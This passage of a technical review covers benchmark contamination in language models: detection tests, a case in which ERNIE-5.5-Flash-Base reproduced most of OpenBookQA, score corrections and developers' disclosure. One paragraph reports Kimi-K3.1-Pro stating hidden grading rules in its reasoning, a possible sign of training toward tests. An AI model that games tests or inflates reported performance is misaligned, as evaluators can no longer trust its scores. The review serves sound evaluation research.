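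False alarms also occur when the order is not arbitrary. With a much stricter threshold of 0.001, *MEGAVERSE* (2023) flags instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral on four multilingual benchmarks. XQuAD, one of these benchmarks, has several questions about each passage. If the file keeps them together, each question helps a model predict the next, and the published order will look more probable whether or not the model has trained on it. However, the Gemma base model was not flagged, and it should have been if the order alone were the cause.

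The order test is poorly suited to instruction mixtures because developers normally shuffle a mixture before training, which scatters a benchmark's questions among those of many other datasets. A model could therefore train on all of OpenBookQA without ever processing two neighbouring questions in sequence.

### Likelihood and confidence

Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. The most basic likelihood test computes the average log-probability of a question's tokens and treats a high value as a sign of exposure. A variant called Min-K% Prob averages only the least probable tokens, because text from the training data should contain few surprises:

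$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{x_i \in E} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Here *x* is the question and *E* is the K% of its tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. In the heat question and its options, these tokens would probably include "calvin" and "cafeteria". If a model assigns a high probability even to those words, it may have been trained on the question.

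Simple, common phrases also have high probabilities, and larger models predict nearly all text better than smaller ones. A raw value therefore means little unless it is compared with others, such as values for new questions in the same style. Another variant, the Zlib ratio, adjusts for how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, since any model can easily predict repetitive text.

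*PaCoST* (2024) uses a model's confidence in its answers, rather than the probability it assigns to the questions, and compares that confidence on original and reworded versions of 400 questions from each of six benchmarks. Every benchmark looked contaminated for at least some models, and the evidence was especially strong for ARC-Easy, which is plausible because old exam questions are copied on the web. But rewording can make a question clumsier or harder, which would lower a model's confidence even if it had never trained on the original. The test also measures how unlikely a difference is to be due to chance, not how much exposure raised the score.

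*Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) warns that researchers mostly validate detection methods on benchmarks older than those used to judge current models. This matters less for benchmarks from 2018, such as OpenBookQA, than for new mathematics or programming tests.

### CoDeC

CoDeC, short for "contamination detection via context", measures how another question from the same benchmark affects the model's predictions. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, describe four steps:

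1. Compute the average log-probability of the tokens in a benchmark question.
2. Put another question from the same benchmark in front of it and compute the average again, for the original question's tokens only.
3. Subtract the first value from the second.
4. Repeat this for the whole benchmark and report the percentage of questions for which the difference is negative.

For *N* questions, the score is

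$$S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\log P(x_i \mid \text{context}) - \log P(x_i) < 0\right]$$

An extra question usually helps a model that is new to the benchmark by showing it the style and typical subject matter. A model that has trained on the benchmark learns little from the example, which may also interfere with what it has memorised. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination and scores below 60% as generally no evidence. They find that 100 questions are enough for a stable result.

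In tests on 13 models with known training data, CoDeC scored a dataset from the training data higher than one from outside it 99.9% of the time. The figure was 89.6% for the Zlib ratio, 78.5% for Min-K% Prob and 75.7% for the basic likelihood test, with 50% expected by chance.

This comparison may make CoDeC look more accurate than it is, because the two groups contained different kinds of text. The training datasets were mostly large collections such as Wikipedia and GitHub, while the others included many benchmarks, whose questions resemble one another. An extra example should help a model more on uniform text, whether or not the model trained on it. Zawalski and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments are better evidence because they use the same dataset before and after training. Fine-tuning four models on datasets they had not trained on before raised the CoDeC scores above 90%.

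CoDeC can still give false positives. On very diverse datasets, a random example provides little information, and a model can score as high as 60% without having seen the data. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored above 99% on every dataset. Its chat and reasoning training had made it so likely to end a text and start a dialogue that even an identical copy of the question lowered its confidence. Zawalski and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark and looking for outliers.

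Short questions are difficult for CoDeC because Zawalski and colleagues ignore the first ten tokens after the context, so that the switch between texts does not affect the result. This removes all of "Predators eat" and nearly all of the heat question. A tester could add the answer options, but unfamiliar labels or spacing lower the score even for a model that trained on the same question in another template.

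### Four methods in *Task Contamination*

Most of these tests are aimed at the questions used for scoring. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, ask instead whether a model has trained on examples of the task. That includes training-split exposure, and they argue that it makes a result no longer zero-shot. They studied 12 models on 16 classification tasks and on Spider, a benchmark in which the model turns questions into database queries. They used four methods:

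- **Training data inspection** searches the data for examples of the task, where the data are public.
- **Task example extraction** asks an instruction-tuned model to produce training examples.
- **Membership inference** checks whether the model's output matches the dataset's reference answer exactly.
- **Chronological analysis** compares scores on datasets released before and after the model's training data were collected.

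According to Li and Flanigan, the first three methods seldom raise false alarms but miss many cases, while chronological analysis catches more cases but raises more false alarms.

For inspection, they searched the instruction data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two early chat models built on Meta's LLaMA. They found examples of six tasks:

| Model | Task | Examples found | Change from LLaMA's score |
|---|---|---|---|
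| Vicuna | RTE (inference) | 33 | +10.6% |
| Vicuna | WNLI (inference) | 33 | +7.7% |
| Vicuna | QNLI (inference) | 28 | +10.0% |
| Vicuna | FOMC (central bank statements) | 1 | −5.4% |
| Alpaca | SST-2 (film reviews) | 8 | +14.6% |
| Alpaca | NewsMet (metaphors in headlines) | 4 | +7.2% |

Scores rose in all five cases with more than one example, but in only four of the 18 cases in which Li and Flanigan found no examples. A few dozen examples may therefore be enough to affect a score, perhaps by teaching the answer format. The size of the effect is unclear, because Alpaca's largest gain, 24.2%, was on a task that had no examples in Alpaca's data.

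In the GPT-3 series, extraction yielded examples for 3 of the 16 tasks from the early instruction-tuned model davinci-001, and for 13 from the later davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo. Li and Flanigan did not require the examples to match the dataset, since any example of the task could affect a zero-shot score. That makes false alarms more likely than they suggest, because a capable model can invent a film review and label it positive from a description of the task alone. Extraction also missed known cases, including Vicuna's 28 QNLI examples and both of the tasks found in Alpaca's data.

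For Spider, exact matches were stronger evidence that the model had seen the data in training, because the prompts did not include the databases' table and column names. Models that reproduced more of the reference queries also scored higher. This test does not work for multiple-choice benchmarks, because any model that answers correctly gives the same answer as the dataset.

In the chronological analysis, models were much more likely to beat a baseline that always gave the dataset's most common answer when the dataset predated their training data. Of the 51 combinations of model and dataset with no sign of possible exposure, only one scored significantly above this baseline. A fine-tuned comparison model did equally well on old and new datasets, which suggests that the newer ones were not harder.

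OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and ARC were not among the 16 tasks. All three date from 2018, before the training data of any of the 12 models were collected, so release dates cannot separate exposed models from unexposed ones. Chronological analysis would need new questions of the same kind.

### A base model that wrote out OpenBookQA

Qin and colleagues avoid the weakness of half-question prompts by leaving the target out of the prompt altogether. A base model that isn't stopped after answering a few-shot prompt keeps writing questions and answers in the same format, normally ones it has made up.

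The researchers let four base models continue writing in this way and compared the output with 20 benchmarks. They counted a test question as leaked only if a model wrote the complete question, all its options and the right answer together. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but did not accept paraphrases, and they excluded any question that appeared in the prompt.

One of the four was ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which Baidu released on 5 November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026), in *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA*, reported that Baidu's own evaluation put it ahead of the same three rivals that Qin and colleagues tested. These are the shares of test questions that each model reproduced:

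| Benchmark | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ARC-Easy | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PIQA, HellaSwag | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate-level science) | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
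| WinoGrande | 14.4% | 13.8% | 12.7% | 12.6% |

In one run, ERNIE answered an OpenBookQA question about saving money for a holiday and then wrote out the test questions that follow it in the file. Fourteen of the next 15 matched the file completely. For one of these, "Predators eat", which is too short for most text searches, ERNIE also reproduced the four options and the right answer.

Requiring the options to match matters for such short questions, because a model could easily write "Predators eat" by coincidence, but not with the same four options. When Qin and colleagues counted matches on the question text alone, ERNIE's share rose to 89.0%, and Hy3 and MiMo also had matches, equivalent to four questions for Hy3 and one for MiMo.

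WinoGrande is an exception because it consists of twin sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. For example, one sentence describes Sarah as a better surgeon than Maria and asks who "always got the easier cases", and its twin replaces "easier" with "harder". A model that receives one sentence in the prompt can write the other without having trained on it. All four models reproduced similar shares of WinoGrande, including the two with few matches elsewhere, so Qin and colleagues do not count these matches as evidence of leakage. Every model also reproduced 2% to 3% of DROP, perhaps because several DROP questions share a passage that the prompt already contains.

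No such explanation is available for OpenBookQA. The 85.4% is very strong evidence that the test questions were in ERNIE's training data. How they got there is unknown, but ordinary web pages are a less likely route, because searches by FLUX's developers and by Li, Guo and colleagues suggest that such pages would leak more of ARC-Challenge than of OpenBookQA, the reverse of what happened. The order of the output also suggests a source that kept the questions in sequence, such as a copy of the dataset file or a log from an earlier evaluation, rather than a shuffled instruction mixture. None of this shows whether anyone at Baidu included the questions on purpose.

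The test works best when a model has trained on the benchmark's questions in their original order. Training on them in random order would not teach the model which question comes next. The zeros in the table therefore do not rule out that the other models trained on OpenBookQA's test questions, and ARC-Challenge's 2.7% is a minimum. CommonsenseQA was not among the 20 benchmarks.

Baidu does not appear to have replied publicly as of early December 2026. Its release page, *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), recommends the model as "a clean research baseline", meaning that the weights come from the end of pre-training, without any later training. The model is still a poor baseline for OpenBookQA because it can reproduce most of the test from memory.

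Qin and colleagues also looked at later stages of training, using tasks for AI agents. They repeated an earlier study that made small changes to 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops could mean that the models had been trained for the original tasks, or that the changes made the tasks harder.

A second test checked whether the models' reasoning contained hidden grading rules. In nine of 63 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated rules that were not in its instructions, while the older Kimi-K3 did so in one. In a melody-harmonising task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. This evidence is weaker than a complete copy of a test question, because an automatic judge identified the cases and a model might guess some rules from general knowledge.

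### What the Anti-Hack score measures

Qin and colleagues also report an "Anti-Hack" score, which marks every leaked question as wrong but still counts it in the total. ERNIE's OpenBookQA score falls from 98.6% to 14.2% under this measure.

OpenBookQA has 500 test questions, and ERNIE reproduced 427 of them. Even a perfect model with the same leak could score no more than 73 out of 500, or 14.6%. ERNIE's 14.2% means it answered 71 of the remaining 73 questions correctly, an accuracy of 97%, so the 84-point difference should not be read as inflation.

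If *ℓ* is the share of questions that leaked, and *a* is the model's accuracy on the others, then

$$\text{Anti-Hack score} = (1 - \ell) \times a$$

The score thus combines the size of the leak with the model's ability. The published figures make it possible to separate the two:

| Benchmark | Reproduced questions | Ordinary score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on reproduced questions (calculated) | Accuracy on the others (calculated) |
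|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 427 of 500 | 98.6% | 14.2% | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 32 of 1,172 | 98.0% | 95.3% | 100% | 98.0% |
| GPQA-Main | 155 of 448 | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76.1% | 50.2% |

On OpenBookQA, ERNIE did almost as well on the questions it had not reproduced, scoring 97%. There were only 73 of these, so the 95% interval runs from about 91% to 99%, and the leak could have added several points to ERNIE's overall score or almost nothing. Some of the 73 may also have leaked undetected, in which case the 97% is inflated too. As a rough comparison, DeepSeek, Hy3 and MiMo reproduced none of OpenBookQA and scored 95.8%, 94.8% and 88.4%. A similar model without the leak would probably have scored within a few points of ERNIE, because strong models are already close to the maximum.

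Scores on GPQA-Main have more room for inflation. ERNIE was 26 percentage points more accurate on the questions it had reproduced than on the others, where its accuracy was about the same as its rivals' scores on the whole benchmark (47.5% to 50.9%). The reproduced questions might have been easier, but the leak looks like the main reason for ERNIE's lead.

ERNIE's average over all 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first place to last among the four models. Qin and colleagues describe the Anti-Hack score as a conservative measure that gives no credit for leaked questions. It shows how much of a score comes from questions that can no longer test the model, but does not estimate what the model would have scored without the leak. The new ranking partly reflects how much of each test leaked.

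### Which tests can reveal training-split exposure

A tester can apply several of these methods to a benchmark's training questions instead of its test questions:

| Test | What the tester needs | Use for training-split exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a question or guessing a hidden option | written replies | yes, on training questions with distinctive wording |
| Published order against shuffled order | probabilities | rarely, because mixtures are shuffled |
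| Likelihood tests | probabilities | only by comparing the training split with unseen questions |
| CoDeC | probabilities | yes, if the training split scores much higher than the test split |
| Task example extraction | written replies | weak evidence, unless the examples match the training split |
| Writing on past the answer | written output from a base model | yes, if the tester compares the output with the training split |

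Alibaba's developers deliberately trained Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K's training questions, except those that overlapped heavily with the test questions. Zawalski and colleagues report a CoDeC score of 100% on the training split and 27% on the test split. Someone who tested only the test split would have found no sign that the model had been trained on GSM8K questions.

The 100% seems to come from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. In the same results, the 7-billion-parameter version appears to score 68% on the training split and the 72-billion-parameter version 45%. If all three trained on the same questions, CoDeC would not have flagged the largest one. Zawalski and colleagues note that larger models generally score lower, and they think these models rely less on memorisation.

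CoDeC can also give false positives. After a small Pythia model was fine-tuned on part of MMLU, its CoDeC score became high on MMLU questions it had not trained on. A high score on a test split can therefore come from concentrated training on similar questions, even if no test questions leaked.

Instruction tuning also makes testing harder because many developers train a model only to produce the target, not the instruction that precedes it. In one of P3's lettered templates for CommonsenseQA, the target may be just "C". The model is trained to answer the question but not to reproduce it, so tests that look for the question's wording could miss the exposure. These tests should work better when a developer has also included the same data in pre-training, where models normally learn to predict every token, or when a template reverses the task and makes the model write the question.

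A tester can check for this kind of exposure by comparing accuracy on the training questions with accuracy on the questions used for scoring. CommonsenseQA suits this well because its official split is random, so a model that has trained on neither part should do about equally well on both. At around 80% accuracy, the standard error of the difference is 1.2 points, so a lead of three points or more on the training questions would be unlikely to arise by chance. The comparison is less reliable for OpenBookQA because an expert further filtered its validation and test splits. A small gap does not rule out exposure, since a model may have learned the style of the questions without memorising individual answers, or may have trained on both splits.

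## Correcting the score and reporting the overlap

A developer who finds overlap can change the model, the questions or the claim attached to the score. The right choice depends mainly on which questions the model trained on. Labeling the score accurately is enough if the model trained only on the benchmark's training split, but a label cannot correct a score inflated by leaked test questions.

### Retraining, relabelling or dropping the benchmark

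Retraining without the benchmark's questions gives the cleanest result, and comparing the old and new models' scores shows how much the questions contributed. Retraining is affordable when the questions came from the instruction data, because the developer only has to repeat the tuning. The new mixture has to exclude every dataset that contains the questions, so a developer who removes CommonsenseQA also has to remove CoS-E, which reuses them. A leak in pre-training is far more expensive to undo. OpenAI's researchers found a bug in their filter for GPT-3's training data but decided that retraining the model would cost too much.

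Relabelling a score requires no new evaluation. In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) argue that exposure to a training or validation split does not affect comparisons between models developed on those same splits, but rules out claims of zero-shot or few-shot performance. They therefore do not accept GPT-4's GSM8K score as zero-shot in comparisons with other models, because OpenAI had added part of GSM8K's training set to GPT-4's training data. For CommonsenseQA, their rule can cover only exposure to the training split, since published scores come from the validation questions.

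Two models with the same "held-in" label may have had very different training. One developer might use each of OpenBookQA's training questions once, while another might use each in ten wordings over several passes. For choosing between models, giving them the same fine-tuning before comparing them accounts for this difference better than a label does.

Dropping the benchmark makes sense when most of its test questions have leaked into the training data, as happened with OpenBookQA and ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. OpenAI dropped BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, after parts of it got into GPT-4's training data. The developer should explain the omission where the score would have appeared. Otherwise, others will run the test and publish inflated results, and readers cannot rule out that the developer dropped it because the model did badly.

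### Scoring only the clean questions

If only part of a test leaked, the developer can score the model on the rest. Suppose *n*<sub>L</sub> questions leaked and *n*<sub>C</sub> did not, and the model's accuracy on the two groups is *p*<sub>L</sub> and *p*<sub>C</sub>. The gap *d* and its standard error are

$$d = p_L - p_C, \qquad \text{SE}(d) = \sqrt{\frac{p_L(1-p_L)}{n_L} + \frac{p_C(1-p_C)}{n_C}}$$

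The full score exceeds the clean score by *d* times the share of questions that leaked.

For example, a search might flag 75 of OpenBookQA's 500 test questions, the same share (15%) that Google's researchers flagged for FLAN. If the model gets 66 of the 75 right (88%) and 323 of the other 425 (76%), the gap is 12 points, with a standard error of 4.3 points and a 95% interval from about 4 to 20 points. The full score is 77.8%, only 1.8 points above the score on the unflagged questions. Leaving out the flagged questions raises the standard error of the score only slightly, from 1.9 to 2.1 points.

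With only ten flagged questions, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be about 27 points, so the comparison would be useless. But ten questions can add at most two points to the full score, so the developer can leave them out without knowing how much they raised it.

The 12-point gap measures inflation only if the two groups are equally hard, which they may not be. Teachers and websites may copy questions about standard facts more often than questions about obscure ones, and any model would find the standard questions easier. The search method also tends to put very short questions in the clean group whether or not they leaked. On ARC-Challenge, FLAN scored about 57% on the flagged questions and 64% on the others. Exposure should not make a model worse, so the flagged questions were probably harder, unless the difference was due to chance.

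Testing a second model that never trained on the questions can help show whether the flagged ones are easier. Suppose it gets 55 of the 75 flagged questions right (73%) and 281 of the others (66%). About 7 of the 12 points then reflect easier questions, leaving about 5 as the estimated effect of the leak. The standard error of that estimate is about 7 points if the two models' errors are independent, so a test this small may show no measurable effect after the correction.

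OpenCompass, an open-source evaluation toolkit, can report accuracy separately for clean questions, questions found online without their answers, and questions found online with their answers. Accuracy generally rises in that order. The labels come from the web search by Li, Guo and colleagues, so they are the same for every model, which makes it easy to add a comparison model. But they may count a question as leaked when it was not in a particular model's training data, or as clean when it was in the model's instruction data.

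Missed leaks also distort the clean score. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, derive the score that remains after an imperfect search:

$$\text{score} = \frac{(1-\alpha)(1-f)\,p_C + \alpha\, m\, p_L}{(1-\alpha)(1-f) + \alpha\, m}$$

Here *α* is the share of questions that leaked, *m* the share of leaked questions that the search misses, and *f* the share of clean questions that it wrongly removes. In their experiment, Min-K% Prob missed about 14% of leaked questions when it wrongly removed 10% of clean ones. At those rates, filtering works well for small leaks but badly for large ones, which most need correcting. If a model gets 50% of clean questions and 90% of leaked ones right, the filtered score would be 50.7% with a tenth of the test leaked, 53.8% with two-fifths leaked and 65.3% with four-fifths leaked.

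### Rewritten and new questions

Rewording a question does little if the model has learned what the question asks and how to answer it. Chai and colleagues measured this by tuning three models on OpenOrca together with questions from MMLU or TruthfulQA, three copies of each. They tuned clean versions on OpenOrca alone. The table gives accuracy on the leaked questions in percent, and its last column belongs to a correction method that they propose:

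| Benchmark | Model | Clean model | Contaminated model | Contaminated model, reworded questions | Contaminated model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Mistral | 45.1 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 45.8 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 67.0 | 90.5 | 87.2 | 78.5 |
| | Llama 3 | 57.6 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 74.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Mistral | 28.7 | 97.6 | 97.1 | 53.3 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 55.5 | 97.6 | 95.2 | 62.0 |
| | Llama 3 | 47.4 | 98.6 | 98.1 | 53.6 |

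Rewording lowered the contaminated models' scores by 3 points at most. The clean models also lost up to 2 points on MMLU and 4 on TruthfulQA, so some of the decline probably came from harder or clumsier wording. If a model's score barely changes when OpenBookQA is reworded, that does not show the model is clean.

Researchers could avoid this problem by writing new questions, using the published science facts for OpenBookQA or ConceptNet for CommonsenseQA. The new questions would need to match the old ones in style and difficulty, which researchers could check by testing a model trained on neither set. Sampling error again limits the result. With 500 old and 500 new questions and accuracy around 77%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 5 points.

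Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that new questions also stay new only for a while, because later models train on more recent data, and that replacing them regularly costs money and makes progress hard to track over the years. Keeping the questions private helps, but requires everyone to trust the organisation that holds them. Testing a model through a company's service also sends the questions to that company, which may store and train on them.

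Some newer benchmarks include a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find and delete copies of the benchmark. It does little to keep benchmark questions out of instruction mixtures, because a template normally copies only the question, the options and the answer, and omits a canary stored elsewhere in the file.

### Correction during answering

Chai and colleagues propose training a small network to adjust the suspect model's embeddings of a question's tokens, so that the model's answers move closer to those of a reference model. The network changes no embedding value by more than 0.001, and the method leaves the questions and the model's weights unchanged. The reference is normally the base model from which the suspect was tuned. They train the network on 400 benchmark questions that are not in the final test.

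The correction removed almost all of the inflation for Mistral on MMLU but only about half of it for Llama 3. On TruthfulQA, Mistral's corrected score was still almost 25 points too high. Chai and colleagues could measure the remaining inflation because they had clean versions of the models for comparison. Someone correcting a published model would not have a clean version, so they would not know how much inflation remained.

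When Chai and colleagues allowed larger changes by raising the limit to 0.003, Llama 3's remaining inflation on MMLU fell from 16.5 points to 3.4. But its loss on the other benchmark, which had not leaked, rose from 4.1 points to 7.0.

Other methods either removed less of the inflation or did more damage. Having another language model rewrite the questions caused almost no damage, but left Llama 3 at 88.6% on the leaked MMLU questions. Editing the neurons that seemed responsible for memorised answers lowered scores on the benchmark that had not leaked by 6 to 26 points, compared with 1 to 4 points for the embedding method at its normal setting.

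The correction also reduces the gain from learning on related questions. On TruthfulQA questions that had not leaked, the contaminated models beat the clean ones by 31 to 59 points before the correction and by 7 to 30 points after it. Removing that lead is right when the score is used to claim performance on an unseen dataset, but in an ordinary supervised score it discounts ability that the training split is meant to teach.

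For models tuned on Flan data, a suitable reference model may be hard to find. Chai and colleagues treat OpenOrca as clean, which is reasonable for MMLU's test questions, but OpenOrca probably contains training questions from OpenBookQA, ARC and CommonsenseQA. A base model such as OLMo-7B-0424 may have trained on the same material. In Chai and colleagues' experiments, the method still worked when the reference model had trained on up to 30% of the test items, but it is unknown whether it would work with a reference model trained on a whole training split. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so it cannot correct scores for models available only as a service.

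### How many developers report overlap

Zhang and colleagues reviewed the flagship models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. They asked whether the training data were public or, failing that, whether the developer had published overlap figures for its reported benchmarks with a clear description of the method. Nine models passed:

- Pythia, OLMo, RedPajama-INCITE and StarCoder 2 had public training data.
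- GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Palmyra X V3 and Apple Intelligence had published figures or a description of how the developer filtered the data beforehand.

The other 21 included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google had published some information about overlap, but too little about its method. The nine seem to include three developers who released information after Zhang and colleagues contacted them, although the abstract calls these three "additional".

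This standard was easy to meet, since Zhang and colleagues did not judge the quality of anyone's search. GPT-4 met it, but they also cite GPT-4 as a warning. OpenAI had reported no contamination on CodeForces problems, but an outside tester found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

One proposal is that every developer that reports a score on a public test should publish its training data, an overlap figure for that test, or both. The developer would choose which benchmarks to report and how to search for overlap. Proponents compare the figure to a confidence interval, which statisticians are expected to give with a result, though no one dictates which results they publish.

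Zhang and colleagues define overlap by the test data found in training, although they say the idea could extend to whole tasks. A figure based on this definition would not reveal most of the overlap in instruction mixtures, so readers need a second figure for the benchmark's training split.

In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose publishing an audit of the score instead. Several copies of a model each delete part of a question, reword the rest and add irrelevant text, and another copy answers from the combined result. A model that has not seen the question before should rarely do better this way than with the full question. Song and colleagues found such gains in several models and attribute them to reactivated memories of the benchmark. But they used only 100 questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 4 points. Several rewordings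 might also help a model understand a question it has never seen.

### Disclosure in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA's reporting has improved greatly since the 2024 review, in which Nemotron-4-340B failed for lack of any overlap analysis. For its 2026 models, NVIDIA published a detailed decontamination pipeline. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* also announces the release of pre-training and post-training datasets, training recipes and model weights, so outsiders can search that data for benchmarks that NVIDIA did not check.

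NVIDIA tested Nemotron 3.5 Super on ARC-Challenge in 12 Indian languages before and after further pre-training that included machine-translated web pages and question-answering text. The score rose from 84.2% to 92.8%. The most likely reason is that the model got better at the languages, since all five Indian-language benchmarks improved. Still, an English page that quotes an ARC question could have been translated along with the rest, and a search for the English wording would not find the translation. The model also started from Nemotron 3 Super and was trained on a larger model's predictions, so a complete account of its exposure to ARC questions has to cover those models' training data too.

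Baidu's release page for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base gives little detail about overlap. Its phrase "clean research baseline" doesn't specify a benchmark, search method or overlap figure, and a reader could easily take it to mean that the training data contained no test questions.

Public data let other people find overlap that the developer missed, which is a large advantage over the developer's own figures. Spiesberger and colleagues found the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's data this way. A table of overlap figures would have included them only if the developers had already searched for ZebraLogic.

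### Reasons for withholding, and the replies

Competition is the most familiar reason for keeping training data secret. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 cited competition and the safety implications of large models as reasons for not describing how the training dataset was built. Copyright lawsuits probably also discourage companies from discussing their sources. Neither competition nor the risk of lawsuits is a good reason to withhold overlap figures, which reveal almost nothing about the rest of the data. OpenAI published overlap figures for GPT-4 while keeping the data private.

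Another objection is that the figures are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues accept much of this. Word searches miss some overlap and flag some false matches, and developers' figures are hard to compare because their settings differ. Some developers may not have a full record of which data they used at each stage. Zhang and colleagues reply that searching the training data is still much more informative than testing the finished model from outside. A developer can also state what its search would miss.

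Disclosure can make an honest developer look worse than its rivals, because a thorough search usually finds more overlap than a poor one. Reporting contamination also doesn't help sell a model. Zhang and colleagues first tried to get developers to adopt a common protocol with shared benchmarks and software. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but the plan stalled, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of incentives.

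Sainz and colleagues want reviewers to check for contamination, and conferences to flag published papers whose conclusions it undermines. That could work for researchers who use someone else's model, but it puts little pressure on a company that announces its scores on its own website.

### Public databases

Sainz and colleagues also called for a public registry of contamination cases, and several of them helped to organise one in 2024. The CONDA workshop's *Call for Shared Task Participation* (2024) invited anyone to submit evidence of contamination to a database on Hugging Face. Each entry had to identify an evaluation dataset and a training corpus or model, and give the evidence. Contributors could also submit evidence that a corpus or model was clean, and the organisers reviewed each submission. By late June 2024, 23 contributors had made 566 submissions, with estimates of the percentage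 contaminated.

Anyone looking up OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA or ARC there should also search for collections such as P3 and Flan, because the evidence could be listed under those names. Evidence about CommonsenseQA could also be under CoS-E. A missing entry may only mean that nobody submitted one, which is likely because the database depended on 23 people.

The *LM Contamination Index*, from the HiTZ research centre at the University of the Basque Country, uses three labels and leaves an entry blank if nobody has run an experiment. "Contaminated" requires evidence, such as a copy in the training data or a model that can generate examples from the dataset. "Suspicious" means the model can give details of the dataset but has not reproduced it. "Clean" means a check found no signs of contamination.

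Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* publishes the share of questions found in several large collections of mostly web text. These are some of its figures, in percent, for two training collections and two Common Crawl releases from 2025:

| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | CC-2025-08 | CC-2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 10.8 | 15.6 | 30.2 | 12.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
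| ARC-Easy | 1.3 | 31.7 | 9.5 | 6.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.8 | 34.1 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

The high figures for OpenBookQA are surprising, because FLUX found only one matching document among 62 million. The system behind the high figures searches for the question without its options. If it treats a short stem as a single string, "Predators eat" would match any page that contains that phrase. That could explain a steady 10% to 15%. The jump to 30.2% looks more like real copies on a few pages in that crawl, since Social IQa's share also rose, from 0.2% to 4.4%, and then fell back.

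ARC's high rates in DCLM-baseline may come from the dataset's web filter, which favoured pages that resemble instructions and explanations. Pages of exam questions may fit that description well. None of these collections is an instruction mixture, so CommonsenseQA's low rates in them are not evidence about a model tuned on Flan.

### A statement for an invented model

Suppose a developer tunes an open base model on a random 5% of Flan 2022's prompts, with new answers from a stronger model, and calls the result Heron-7B. It scores 78.5% on CommonsenseQA. The developer has searched all of the base model's pre-training data and all of the tuning data, and could publish this with the score:

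| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Benchmark and split scored | CommonsenseQA, 1,221 validation questions, because the test answers are not public |
| Prompt | five lettered options, no solved examples |
| Route | CommonsenseQA's training questions entered the tuning data through CoS-E 1.11, P3 and Flan 2022 |
| Method of search | row labels first, then the text of each question without its template or options; two people read every match for short questions; the search would miss paraphrases and translations |
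| Result, training split | 4,212 of 9,741 questions (43%), all in the tuning data |
| Result, validation split | 6 of 1,221 questions (0.5%), all on web pages in the pre-training data |
| Score without those 6 | 78.4%, with a 95% margin of 2.3 points |
| Unknown | whether the model that wrote the new answers had trained on CommonsenseQA |
| Claim that remains | Heron-7B reaches this accuracy on new CommonsenseQA questions after training on others from the same benchmark; the score is not evidence about datasets or tasks that are new to it |
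| Label in results tables | "CommonsenseQA (held-in, no examples in prompt)" |
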